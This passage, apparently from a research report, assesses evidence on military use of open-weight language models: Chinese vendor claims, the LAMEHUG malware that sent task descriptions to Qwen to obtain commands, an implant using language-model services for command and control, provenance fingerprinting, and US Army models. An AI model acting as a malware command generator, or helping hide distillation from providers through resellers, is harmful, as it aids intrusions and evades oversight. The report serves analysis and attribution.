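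Patents can be better evidence about hardware, because applicants sometimes name the chips they used in an experiment. In June 2025 the PLA Rocket Force University of Engineering filed a patent for detecting targets in satellite or aerial images and said it had trained the model on Nvidia A100s. Over two years, Reuters found 35 applications from NUDT and the Seven Sons that referred to A100s, and 15 related to AI that cited Huawei's Ascend chips. The applications show that A100s were still familiar equipment in those laboratories, but not how many chips the laboratories had or when the chips reached China. Much of the work may not have involved language models.

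### DataExa's military model

Outsiders can sometimes check a company's claims against its own technical material. DataExa, a software company from Xiamen, sells what it calls China's first military large model, Tianji. It advertises more than 70 uses, including combat command and the coordination of unmanned swarms. Haver collected three items that give a better idea of what Tianji contains.

In an October 2023 press release, DataExa said it had developed Tianji with a platform that integrates ChatGLM, Llama and BLOOM. A promotional video from November shows Tianji's interface, where ChatGLM appears to run the chatbot for intelligence analysts. In September 2024 the company applied to patent a way of fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen into a military model.

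The video is the best evidence of the three because it connects a base model with a particular function of the product, though a company can stage a demonstration. The press release doesn't show that Tianji ever used Llama or BLOOM, because a platform can offer models that a given product doesn't use. The patent may mean that DataExa replaced ChatGLM with Qwen, or only that its engineers tried a second model. Tianji seems to be a brand name for software whose base model can change, so two customers who bought it a year apart might have received different models.

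DataExa advertises that Tianji can cross-check whether intelligence is genuine, but in the patent application the company's engineers want to make a military model less likely to invent facts. Applicants usually explain what is wrong with existing methods, so patents are a good place to look for weaknesses that sales material leaves out.

DataExa also says its clients include PLA theatre commands (the regional joint headquarters), the army, the navy and NORINCO. But the company has been in business since 2014, and its client list doesn't show that any of them bought Tianji.

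### TRS and its named customers

According to Haver, the 2024 annual report of TRS (拓尔思), a listed software company, suggests that customers of its open-source intelligence (OSINT) model include "multiple defense departments", the National University of Defense Technology and the PLA National Defense University. TRS says the model comes from its general product, Tuotian, which uses DeepSeek. Haver drew on these company claims in judging that the PLA was probably using DeepSeek for intelligence.

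TRS's claim that two military universities are customers is good evidence that it supplied them with something. At the front of 拓尔思's *2024 年年度报告* (2025), the full annual report, the directors and senior managers guarantee that its contents are true, accurate and complete, and accept legal liability for them. TRS therefore has more to lose from a false statement than an unlisted company making claims on its website, and the universities could easily find out if it had invented the claim.

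拓尔思's *2024年度财务决算报告* (2025), a summary of the company's accounts, records that the auditors gave the financial statements a clean opinion. That opinion covers figures such as the year's revenue of 777 million yuan, but not whether a language model gives good answers or how often an officer uses it.

TRS's OSINT business appears to be small. The company reported 25 million yuan ($3.4 million) in OSINT revenue for 2024, about 3 percent of its total, and said the business had gained 90 new defence customers. If all the revenue came from those 90, they paid an average of about 280,000 yuan ($38,000) each that year, but the real average was probably lower because older customers presumably paid some of it. That is enough for subscriptions, data or trials but too little for a large intelligence system, although some customers may have signed contracts that they would pay for later.

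It's also unclear which DeepSeek model TRS used. In *2024 年年度报告摘要* (拓尔思, 2025), the summary of its annual report, TRS says it adopted DeepSeek as Tuotian's base model in April 2024, nine months before R1 made DeepSeek famous. A chronology in *Research on the Application of DeepSeek in Aerospace Scientific Research and Production* (Min, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the release of V2 to May 2024. If TRS's date is right, it must have started with one of the weaker early models, such as the general one from November 2023. It added R1 later, according to a press release from March 2025.

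The verb in the Chinese report, *jieru*, means roughly "to connect to". Chinese companies use it both for installing a model and for sending requests to one hosted elsewhere, so the sentence does not establish that TRS downloaded any weights. TRS also published the report in April 2025, when a company could boast of having discovered DeepSeek early. Its half-year report from the summer of 2024 would be a useful check, because mentioning DeepSeek would have impressed few investors then.

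The two named customers are universities, which might use the model for teaching, research or following foreign military news. Any of these could be routine. An intelligence department that depends on the model would be more significant, but the phrase "multiple defense departments" is too vague to establish that one does.

### The NORINCO vehicle

In October 2025 Reuters reported that NORINCO had unveiled the P60, a military vehicle "powered by DeepSeek", in February. Reuters said the vehicle could carry out combat-support operations by itself at 50 kilometres per hour, and that Communist Party officials had praised it in press statements.

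The vehicle exists. NORINCO showed it at IDEX, an arms fair in Abu Dhabi, from 17 to 21 February. Asia Times noticed in online footage that the sign at the stand called it the CS/VP16B. Army Recognition's *China expands its Lynx family with the new CS/VP16B*, a trade report on the exhibit, describes a six-wheeled carrier for up to a tonne of supplies, with room to evacuate two wounded soldiers. It gives the same speed of 50 kilometres per hour but doesn't mention DeepSeek.

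The claim about DeepSeek came from Landship, a Chongqing company that makes self-driving software for military vehicles. According to Asia Times, Landship announced on 27 February, six days after the fair closed, that it had deployed DeepSeek in the P60 alongside its own civilian driving software. The vehicle could therefore presumably drive itself without DeepSeek, and it is unclear from the announcement what the language model added.

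Landship's own plans make the claim more doubtful. Its white paper on military uses of DeepSeek, *DeepSeek 军用场景智能化应用白皮书* (2025), was in circulation by 11 February and never mentions the P60. According to the paper's schedule for the year, Landship planned to get R1 running on Huawei's computer for self-driving vehicles in March and to demonstrate off-road driving with DeepSeek some months later. Yet by the end of February, the company was saying that DeepSeek was already in a vehicle. Its engineers may have been ahead of schedule, or they may have added something simple, such as a way to give the vehicle orders in ordinary language.

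The technical targets also suggest a limited role. Landship wanted R1 to respond five times a second and Janus-Pro 7B, a DeepSeek model that can interpret images, to respond once a second. At 50 kilometres per hour the vehicle covers nearly 14 metres in a second, which is too far to travel between checks of the ground ahead. Landship probably meant one of the small distilled versions of R1, since the full model wouldn't fit in a vehicle. A small model could interpret an order or suggest a route while the conventional software avoided ditches.

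Civilian carmakers made similar announcements that month. Dongfeng's off-road brand said on 8 February that it would put R1 in its vehicles, according to Gasgoo's *Dongfeng Motor's MHERO integrates DeepSeek-R1 AI model onto MHERO 917* (2025). SAIC Volkswagen used DeepSeek for conversation in the cabin, as S&P Global's *SAIC Volkswagen integrates DeepSeek AI model into smart cockpit* explains. Readers can easily take "powered by DeepSeek" to mean that the model steers a military vehicle, though they wouldn't conclude that about the Volkswagen.

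Showing the carrier at IDEX is not evidence that the PLA bought it. Chinese companies use IDEX to find foreign customers, and Al-Monitor's *China's defense companies out in full force at UAE's IDEX* (2025) counted 59 of them at that year's fair and the naval show beside it. The PLA might well want such a carrier, since the Lynx series began as a light vehicle for the PLA, but none of these accounts reports an order.

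The claim nevertheless grew as others repeated it. After the Reuters investigation, Army Recognition, which had left DeepSeek out of its report from the fair, published *Chinese army adopts DeepSeek to integrate AI into battlefield operations*. The article credits Reuters with documenting "early field uses" of DeepSeek, including autonomous ground support, although Reuters had said it couldn't establish whether all the products in its documents had been built. It then uses the CS/VP16B to illustrate how an autonomous support vehicle might work, so a reader could easily think that the PLA already uses DeepSeek to drive it.

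### Why sellers overstate

Landship's white paper is mostly a list of things that DeepSeek "can" do, with no test results. Some of these claims are wrong. The paper says that DeepSeek keeps updating its own parameters as it receives new battlefield data, but a downloaded model's weights stay the same unless someone retrains it. It also proposes protecting military data with DeepSeek's encryption algorithms, though a language model is not an encryption system. A short section says that the technology may be unreliable in bad weather or under electronic interference. The last pages give a telephone number for prospective partners.

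According to Reuters, Landship's researchers said their technology, built on Huawei chips, could rapidly identify targets in satellite images and coordinate with radars and aircraft. In the white paper, the company makes these claims about DeepSeek in general and mentions Huawei's hardware mainly in its plans for 2025. A reader of the news story would reasonably assume that Landship had a finished product, but the white paper doesn't describe one.

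Companies had good commercial reasons to exaggerate in early 2025. PLA buyers had begun to name DeepSeek in their notices, so a supplier without a DeepSeek product risked looking out of date. TRS had just gone from a profit of 36 million yuan in 2023 to a loss of 94 million, and its managers needed to show investors a promising new business. Military secrecy also makes exaggeration safer, because a disappointed customer is unlikely to complain in public. Haver warns that companies selling these tools have an incentive to overstate how well the tools work and play down their faults.

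Sellers may also hide which base model a product uses. In 2023 DataExa could present Llama as a selling point. Two years later, Cheung and Lau found, 100 Trust was using Chinese components as a key selling point. A company whose product still contained an American base model would now have reason not to disclose it. Company claims may therefore make DeepSeek look more common in military products than it is, and Llama less common.

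The companies behind the three main claims would face different consequences if those claims were false. TRS's directors could face legal trouble for inventing a customer, so their report is the best evidence of a delivery. Landship risks very little by writing that DeepSeek "can" guide a drone, since nobody can prove that it never will. NORINCO had to put a real vehicle on its stand, where visitors could inspect the wheels and cargo bed, but they could not see which model, if any, was running on the computer.

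Buyers' documents would test the companies' claims better than more statements from sellers. NUDT publishes records of at least some of its purchases, so an award notice that names TRS might show what the university bought and for how much. For the P60, even a simple trial would help, in which the same vehicle drives the same rough course with DeepSeek switched on and then off.

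## Recovered software, provider logs and model fingerprints

Someone who gets hold of the software on a military vehicle's computer can sometimes tell which model it runs, which visitors to an arms fair can't. Software and usage records can also prove that somebody used a model, whereas procurement notices and patents mostly show an intention to use one. Such evidence is rare, and the best public example involves Russia, not China.

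### LAMEHUG

On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, received reports of suspicious emails sent to government bodies, according to The Hacker News (2025). The emails appeared to come from a ministry official and carried a malicious program that CERT-UA named LAMEHUG. The program collected basic information about the victim's computer, searched common folders for documents, and sent them to the attackers, according to *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), an announcement from SSSCIP, the agency that runs CERT-UA.

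Most programs of this kind contain the commands they will run. LAMEHUG instead contained plain-language descriptions of its tasks, which it sent to a language model to turn into commands. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking tools and methods, lists the model as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model for writing software. LAMEHUG reached it through Hugging Face, a platform that distributes open-weight models and lets customers send requests to hosted copies.

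SSSCIP didn't name the model in its announcement, but identifying it was probably easy. A program that uses a service with many models has to specify which one to use. The attackers wrote LAMEHUG in Python and packed it into a single file with a common tool, and analysts can usually unpack such files into readable code. They could therefore probably read the model's exact name in the code, which is much better evidence than a patent that lists many models.

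Outsiders can be nearly sure which model was used but only moderately sure who used it. CERT-UA has moderate confidence that the attackers belonged to APT28, a hacking group also known as Fancy Bear. SSSCIP says that Russian special services control the group, and Resilience Media, a defence technology news site, links it to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The law firm Mishcon de Reya noted in *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) that CERT-UA had not given its reasons for the attribution. With many Chinese notices, by contrast, the buyer is clearly military but nobody knows which model it ended up with, if any.

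If CERT-UA is right, a military intelligence service has used an open-weight model in a real operation. Public evidence doesn't show that the PLA has done the same. But one campaign doesn't amount to routine use, and SSSCIP doesn't report what the attackers stole or whether the model helped them. LAMEHUG may have been an experiment, since a programmer could have written the same few commands in advance.

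The attackers also didn't need open weights, because they used a hosted copy of Qwen. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up about 64 gigabytes, which is too much for an ordinary office computer, so LAMEHUG had to query a copy running elsewhere. If the attackers had run the model on their own server, the program might have contained only the server's address, and the model's name might never have become public.

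### Later cases

The same group doesn't seem to have switched to this kind of malware. IntelFusions' *Russia's APT28 hides its spy traffic in a free web tool* (2026) summarises Recorded Future's research on a campaign from September 2025 to April 2026 against governments, diplomats and defence manufacturers in Romania, Spain and Türkiye. Recorded Future attributes the campaign to APT28, again with moderate confidence. The malicious program was an ordinary script. The attackers could have used a language model to write it, but the finished script wouldn't necessarily show that.

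Cisco Talos found a program called CLOSEDQUORUM that goes further than LAMEHUG. It gets its instructions from four language-model services instead of a server run by the attackers, according to Capstone Technologies Group's *CLOSEDQUORUM and CAIRN Mark the First Reported Autonomous AI C2 Implant*. Capstone's account doesn't connect CLOSEDQUORUM with any armed force.

Talos has also collected logs of prompts from the computers of attackers who were using tools such as Claude Code and Gemini. Biasini (2026) analysed these logs in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* The tools rely on cloud services, so their providers could have seen the same prompts. But the approach could also work for a downloaded model, because many programs that run models locally save the user's conversations. The user's computer may then hold the only record.

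### What hosts can see

LAMEHUG left traces in at least two other places, the victim's network and possibly the hosting service's logs. Splunk's *Analytics Story* advises security staff to look for traffic to Hugging Face's model service, which is abnormal on most office networks. The hosting service could have logged the requests, but the program ran on the victims' computers, so the logs alone would have shown the addresses of Ukrainian offices and an account that anyone might have opened. Alibaba had no part in the exchange unless it was hosting the copy of the model.

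Open-weight models make such logs harder to find, because many companies can host the same model. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) found fifteen separate endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies' servers. To learn whether an army had rented that model, an investigator would have to ask every host, and DeepSeek might have no relevant records.

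Far fewer companies hold the logs for a model whose weights are private. In September 2026, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) accused six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), describes millions of requests since at least late 2024. It says the developers hid these requests by buying access through resellers that remove details about the user, using proxies known as "transfer stations", and sharing subscriptions among teams of engineers.

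Distilling a leading model takes so many requests that the provider can notice the traffic even when the customer hides behind resellers. A headquarters that sent fifty questions a day through the same resellers would look like any small business. Provider logs are therefore much more useful for detecting distillation than ordinary military use, and they contain no record of a model that an army runs itself.

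### Why download counts don't help

Hugging Face publishes download counts, but people misread them even in a simple case. In November 2026, the security firm malspark scanned the platform's 3.27 million public model repositories and found five models with malicious additions, which had 2,428 downloads between them (ThreatRoundup, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT*, 2026). In the headline of its own report, malspark counted these downloads as more than 2,400 "victims". But 1,946 of the downloads were of two models whose hidden malware had nothing to activate it until an update on 26 November, one day before the count. Most people who had downloaded those two models probably never ran the malware.

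Military users would be harder still to count. A download may come from a student, an automated scanner or an engineer retrying a failed download. The public count doesn't identify who downloaded the model, and even the platform's private records might show only a contractor's office or a university. People also copy models to other sites. One of the five malicious models had a duplicate on Ollama, another distribution service, and Chinese users can get many models from Alibaba's ModelScope without visiting Hugging Face. A sudden rise in Qwen downloads shows that the model is popular, but military buyers' notices show that too.

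### Comparing weights

If investigators obtain a model that a contractor sells under its own brand name, they can test whether it was derived from a known base model. The most reliable test is to compare the two models' weights. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so patterns from the original training survive.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) compares models using a simple pattern in their weights. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each with its own tables of weights. For certain tables, Yoon and colleagues calculate the spread of the weights (their standard deviation) in every layer. If the spread rises and falls at the same layers in two models, the models probably share an origin.

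They applied this to Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and found an average correlation of 0.927 with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most pairs of models in their comparison scored between 0.3 and 0.7. They concluded that Huawei had built Pangu from Qwen, which Huawei denied. The group, which published as Honest AGI Community, isn't well known, but anyone can repeat the calculation because both companies released their weights.

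*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) describes a stricter test of whether two models are related. Every language model has a table that gives each word or word fragment a list of numbers, and two models trained separately arrange these lists in unrelated ways. The test calculates the rotation that best lines up one model's table with the other's. If the models are related, this rotation leaves nearly everything in place or only reorders the columns, and the test gives the probability that this would happen by chance.

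Zhang and Goldstein's method made no errors on a shared benchmark. Yoon and colleagues' simpler method found 99.2 percent of the related pairs at a setting that wrongly flagged 1 percent of unrelated pairs, while the weakest of the older methods found 37.4 percent at the same setting. Zhang and Goldstein's method could still miss a match if someone is trying to hide a model's origin, and they acknowledge that some ways of rearranging the weights might escape detection.

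Weight tests are less reliable for distantly related models. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, compared more than 110 pairs and found that earlier tests often failed to distinguish unrelated models from models of different sizes in the same series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their own measure separated the two groups much better. This matters little for a fine-tuned military model, because models that shared a base scored high on all the tests.

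### Comparing answers

Investigators who don't have a model's weights can still prompt it and compare its answers with those of possible base models. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gave pairs of models the beginnings of random sentences and checked whether they chose the same next word more often than unrelated models did. Across more than 600 models, 90 to 95 percent of the relationships the test reported were real, and the test found 80 to 90 percent of the relationships that existed. The largest models had only 4 billion weights, and the researchers warn that heavy fine-tuning can hide a relationship.

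*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether two models are related by using multiple-choice questions that the base model gets wrong in an unusual way. Unrelated models often agree on right answers, but they're less likely to share forty unusual mistakes. The test identified 87.8 percent of related pairs while wrongly flagging 1 percent of unrelated ones, and the best of four older tests identified 19.4 percent. Much of that gap came from differences in question format. With the same plain format throughout, Stemma identified 89.8 percent and the best older test 81.6 percent.

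If investigators compare a military model with 50 unrelated base models, using a test with a 1 percent false-positive rate and independent errors, they have about a 40 percent chance of at least one false match. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this by controlling the error rate for the whole list of candidates. In an experiment with two true relatives among 50 candidates, the method included both 96 percent of the time and returned an average of 2.1 candidates.

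Parikh's test is the easiest to carry out. It uses a model's one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell". Most models answer "lavender", but one may repeatedly answer "petrichor", and such differences can identify it. With forty answers, the test identified the right model from 94 known ones 92.5 percent of the time. When Parikh checked 96 OpenRouter endpoints, one listed as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was running Google's Gemma 4. The audit took nearly 37,000 requests and cost $7.20.

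A customised military model wouldn't be among the 94, so the test could only identify the most similar model among them. Parikh had this problem with Palmyra X5, a commercial model whose maker, Writer, has not named a base for it. Its answers most closely matched those of a Qwen model, and vice versa. Parikh points out that this doesn't prove that one was built on the other. Two models can answer alike because they were trained on similar material, or because one was trained on the other's outputs.

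Distillation causes even more trouble when investigators have only a piece of text, such as a leaked briefing or a propaganda post. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to name the laboratory behind AI-written stories and articles. Claude Opus 5.5 was right for 98 percent of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For the other eight laboratories, including the Chinese ones, no model they tested did better than about 35 percent. The three best models attributed at least 89 percent of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Desai and colleagues think distillation may be the reason, since Anthropic has accused both companies of it. Someone using this method on Chinese military propaganda could easily attribute a Chinese open-weight model's text to an American model.

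### Asking the model what it is

Investigators could also ask a model who made it. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. Models from the large American companies can do much better. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave the right family name in 314 of 320 trials.

In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) treated a model's wrong answers about itself as possible signs of distillation. They used manipulative prompts to try to make eight models contradict known facts about themselves, and another model judged the replies. On the loosest measure, DeepSeek-V3 contradicted those facts in 34 percent of attempts. The figure fell to 7 percent when they ignored cases where the question could have suggested the name the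 model gave. GLM-4-Plus and Qwen-Max also gave many suspicious replies, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave almost none.

Lee and colleagues' second test compared models' answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o on a scale from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.10 and Llama 3.1 scored 3.63. To check the measure, they fine-tuned a small Qwen model, and its score rose with each round of training. But they trained it on the evaluation data, so the rise is not very surprising.

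People who checked a sample of the first test's results agreed with 78 to 90 percent of the contradictions the judge found on the loosest measure, and with at least 96 percent on a stricter one. These figures measure how well the judge read the replies, but not how often the test correctly detects distillation, because for most of the models nobody outside the developers knew whether those models had been distilled. Microsoft's Phi-4 mostly named Microsoft as its developer, even though Lee and colleagues describe it as explicitly designed to learn from GPT. Models can also pick up false identities from chatbot conversations people post online.

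The most useful result for tracking military models is that training can easily remove false claims about a model's identity. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B falsely claimed to be another known model in 21 percent of attempts, but the version Alibaba trained to follow instructions never did. A contractor could probably get the same effect by training the model on some examples in which it identifies itself by the contractor's brand name.

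### What access the tests need

| Test | Access needed | Reported result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights (Zhang and Goldstein) | Both models' weights | No errors on one benchmark | Deliberate rearrangement of the weights |
| Multiple-choice questions (*Stemma*) | Answers from the suspect model, and the base model's word probabilities | 87.8% of related pairs found, with 1% false positives | An owner who changes how the model answers such questions |
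| One-word answers (Parikh) | Answers from the suspect model | Right model among 94 in 92.5% of cases | Customised models are not on the list |
| Judging a text (Desai and colleagues) | One text | 98% for three American laboratories, at most about 35% for others | Models that write like their competitors' |
| Asking the model (*Just Ask*) | Answers from the suspect model | 11 of 41 named the wrong developer | A little fine-tuning |

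Outsiders normally have none of this access to an isolated military network, and even when a text does get out, an officer has probably edited it.

There are a few ways around this. A contractor demonstrating its product at a trade fair might let a visitor ask 40 one-word questions. The visitor would need to allow for hidden instructions, which lowered the accuracy of Parikh's test by 6 to 16 percentage points. The National University of Defense Technology wanted its teaching system to work through WeChat, so students may be able to question the model from their phones. A match would identify only the model behind the demonstration or the classroom tool, and the army could be using a different one elsewhere.

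Captured equipment would be better evidence if its storage is readable. A server from a command post could contain the model's weights, the documents it used and months of conversations, which would show which base model was used and how much people relied on it. A drone's computer is less promising because software for finding targets mostly relies on image recognition. A powerful chip shows that the drone could run some kind of AI model, but investigators would need to recover the model file to know whether it was a language model.

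## Public records from other armed forces

In August 2025, a US Army data engineer told the Army's acquisition magazine which companies' open-weight models his team was running for soldiers. No public evidence on the PLA is as direct. American officials also withhold a lot, but they have confirmed enough for readers to check inferences drawn from papers, contracts and company claims.

### CamoGPT

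Aidan Doyle is an engineer working on CamoGPT, a chatbot from the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center (AI2C). The Army began developing it in late 2023 and deployed it in spring 2024. By August 2025 it had 75,000 users and ran on the military's unclassified and secret networks, according to *ARMY INTELLIGENCE* (Comanse, 2025). Doyle said his team trained no models and would "simply host published, open-source models" from Meta, Google and the French company Mistral. He presumably meant Google's open-weight Gemma models, since its Gemini models are closed.

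This is strong evidence of routine use, because someone who works on the system named the developers and the Army published the user count. The count may include people who tried CamoGPT only once, but DefenseScoop's *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out* (2026) reports that thousands of people used it every day. Neither account shows which of the models was used most, or whether they improved any headquarters' performance.

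CamoGPT would have been hard to find in purchasing records. Doyle's team had three service members and five contractors, and the models cost nothing to download. A search of contract awards might have turned up a small order for software developers that didn't name a model.

### TRACLM

*Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes an even earlier case. Ruiz and Sell work at The Research and Analysis Center (TRAC), part of the Army command responsible for modernisation. In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, TRAC's analysts ran T0, an open model with 3 billion weights, on classified networks during a large Army experiment. It summarised documents, sorted them by topic and judged their tone, but had difficulty with Army jargon. The public account came out two years later, which is about the delay that Cheung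 estimates for Chinese papers.

TRAC then tried training open models on the jargon. It used a script to download more than 4,300 unclassified regulations, manuals and orders from the Army's public website, totaling about 82 million tokens. TRAC made three generations of a model called TRACLM from these documents.

| Version | Base model | Training material | Hardware and training time |
|---|---|---|---|
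| 1 | RedPajama, 3 billion weights | The documents, with little cleaning | 16 V100 chips, 18 hours |
| 2 | Llama 2, 7 billion | Cleaned documents, then 52,000 general questions and answers | 8 A40 chips, 8 hours |
| 3 | Mistral 7B | 500,000 questions and answers based on the documents, and 300,000 general ones | 4 A100 chips, 26 hours |

For the third version, the researchers had Mixtral, a larger open-weight model from Mistral, write the 500,000 questions and answers. The whole process, including that step, took about three days. The four A100 GPUs were a fraction of what the PLA laboratory wanted in May 2025.

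Ruiz and Sell built their own set of tests, MilBench. The part that is easiest to read has 577 multiple-choice questions from West Point courses and the Army's staff college. In four other tests, of 10,000 items each, a model does tasks such as choosing a missing word or recognising a paraphrase. The average score also includes two public tests of general knowledge and truthfulness.

| Model | Army exam questions | Average of all seven tests |
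|---|---|---|
| TRACLM version 3 | 69.9 | 69.2 |
| TRACLM version 2 | 57.7 | 52.2 |
| TRACLM version 1 | 31.5 | 36.1 |
| Mistral 7B, general chat version | 60.8 | 62.7 |
| Mixtral | 70.3 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, general chat version | 72.9 | 63.1 |

The third TRACLM beat Mistral's own chat version by nine points on the exam questions, a gap too large to be chance. But Llama 3 8B, a newer model of similar size, scored three points higher than TRACLM without any Army training. With 577 questions, a three-point difference could easily be luck, so it is fair to conclude only that a new general model had caught up with the specialised one. Some of the staff college questions also came from online study guides, which any of these models might have seen in training.

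Fine-tuning taught TRACLM facts that matter to a supply officer. When the researchers asked about "Class V" supplies for an armoured brigade, TRACLM correctly identified them as ammunition, while a general model built on the same base identified them as repair parts.

TRACLM also shows that asking a model who made it can give the wrong answer. Some phrasings of the question lead the third version to produce a confident answer that OpenAI created it. Ruiz and Sell traced this to statements they had not removed from the general training questions. An investigator who found the model on a captured laptop and asked it who made it could have wrongly concluded that the US Army was using an OpenAI product rather than a French one.

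Ruiz and Sell called their work academic research and urged "extreme caution" before anyone built TRACLM into Army systems. Their work shows that TRACLM reached the design stage. The system in routine use was CamoGPT, whose team did no model training.

### Defense Llama

In November 2024, the San Francisco company Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that it fine-tuned on military doctrine, the laws of war and Pentagon policy. Scale offers the model only on government systems, through its Donovan platform. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) suggests using the model to plan operations and to understand an adversary's vulnerabilities.

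DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils 'Defense Llama' large language model for national security users* (2024) describes a demonstration given to a reporter by Dan Tadross, who runs Scale AI's federal work. Tadross said ordinary models refused too many military questions. In the demonstration, Defense Llama discussed which munition to use against a hardened building near a civilian site, while another commercial model declined to answer. To get the tone right, Scale trained the model on examples that followed the intelligence agencies' style guides.

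Tadross said that some users in combatant commands, the military's regional and functional headquarters, were "able to leverage" the model on certain networks, but he wouldn't say which networks or units. Like TRS's claim about unnamed "defense departments", this is a company's claim of delivery, and it doesn't show that anyone uses the model every week.

Scale's website advertised Defense Llama with a sample answer that recommended guided bombs for an F-35B to drop on a reinforced concrete building. Targeting and munitions experts told The Intercept (2024) that the answer was so flawed that it was useless. One advertisement can't establish how the model performs for trained users on a classified network, but Scale had a strong incentive to pick a good example.

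The start-up Legion Intelligence used Llama to build a chatbot called SOFChat with US Special Operations Command. Meta (2025) says that SOFChat lets special operations forces write intelligence reports 18 times faster and process video nine times faster. These claims concern military effect, the last stage of adoption, but Meta doesn't say how the speeds were measured or whether the faster reports were as good.

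Meta's other examples include Lockheed Martin, which announced in its own release (Lockheed Martin, 2024) that it was using Llama to write code and analyse data. Lockheed is an arms manufacturer, so its use of Llama does not prove that the US Air Force uses the model, just as AVIC's use of DeepSeek does not prove that China's air force does.

### EdgeRunner 20B

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025. That November, WIRED reported that the American military and its contractors were interested in using them for secure, offline work, as summarised in CSET's *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025). Interest is only the first stage of adoption, but one contractor had already published a design.

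The contractor was EdgeRunner AI, a start-up near Seattle that sells software for running models on soldiers' own computers. The company's paper, *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025), describes fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million questions and answers. As with TRACLM, language models wrote the questions and answers from military documents. Another model then checked each pair and passed, corrected or discarded it.

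FitzGerald and colleagues compared the resulting model with GPT-5, OpenAI's leading hosted model at the time, on four tests of military knowledge. Both models have three settings for how long to reason before answering, so there were twelve comparisons. A separate model, built on Llama, graded the answers.

| Test | Questions | Low reasoning | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry and other combat arms | 180 | Tie | Tie | EdgeRunner better |
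| Combat medicine | 446 | Tie | Tie | GPT-5 better |
| Cyber operations | 142 | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | GPT-5 better | EdgeRunner better | EdgeRunner better |

The company says its model "matches or exceeds" GPT-5 with two exceptions. But a tie here means the test found no reliable difference, which doesn't show that the models are equal. On the cyber test at medium reasoning, EdgeRunner made 39 percent more errors than GPT-5, and given the margin of uncertainty, the true figure could be twice as many. Making twelve comparisons also raises the odds that at least one win is due to chance. A strict correction for this leaves GPT-5 with two wins and EdgeRunner with one.

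The general knowledge test is the most informative because it's so large, and the two models' error rates on it were within about 5 percent of each other at every setting. The combat medicine results are more worrying for anyone planning to use the model, since EdgeRunner made about 69 percent more errors than GPT-5 at the high reasoning setting.

FitzGerald and colleagues withhold the actual scores, citing national security, and publish only the differences. An army can't tell from "5 percent fewer errors" whether the model gets one question in fifty wrong or one in three. Three of the four tests also came from a version of the process that produced the training data. The researchers removed near-duplicates, but EdgeRunner had still been trained on similar questions. A former Army cyber expert wrote the fourth test by hand, and EdgeRunner won none of the three comparisons on it.

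The hardware finding is better supported. The base model, gpt-oss-20b, produced 95 tokens a second on a high-end MacBook Pro and 23 on a MacBook Air, both faster than most people read. Researchers who look only for requests to buy servers would miss an army that ran such a model on its laptops.

### From the paper to the Navy

EdgeRunner's later announcements cover several stages of adoption. The first, *EdgeRunner Selected for Dual CRADAs* (EdgeRunner AI), concerns research agreements with Army and Air Force laboratories rather than purchases.

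In April 2026 EdgeRunner won a fixed-price contract to install its platform on a Space Force network for sensitive but unclassified data, according to *EdgeRunner Wins Contract with U.S. Space Force to Develop Domain-Specific AI Agents*. The work was to take six months and include a tool for purchasing staff. The announcement gives no price. The six months would have ended around October, and a renewal would be better evidence of use than the original award.

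By June the Navy had authorised EdgeRunner's software for secret data, according to *U.S. Navy Awards EdgeRunner IL6 Authority to Operate* (EdgeRunner AI). An authority to operate is a security approval that lets Navy programmes install the software. EdgeRunner's chief executive, Tyler Saltsman, called the approval "deployment", but the announcement doesn't name a ship or office that uses the product.

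In August EdgeRunner and AI2C announced EdgeRunner-Camo, a model for the Army trained partly on data from CamoGPT. They said it cut error rates by up to 37 percent on six new Army tests, according to IC News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate*. The announcement calls the model open-weight, but it is more likely a restricted model built on an unnamed open-weight base. EdgeRunner and AI2C used a secure training environment for controlled Army data, and they plan to offer the model to national security partners but don't mention a public download.

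None of the contracts or approvals identifies the model inside the product. Meta described EdgeRunner's model as based on Llama in September 2025, and a month later EdgeRunner's researchers were writing about OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. As with DataExa's Tianji, the base model changes while the brand stays the same. The Navy's approval of EdgeRunner is therefore poor evidence that the Navy uses an OpenAI model.

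### Closed models and office work

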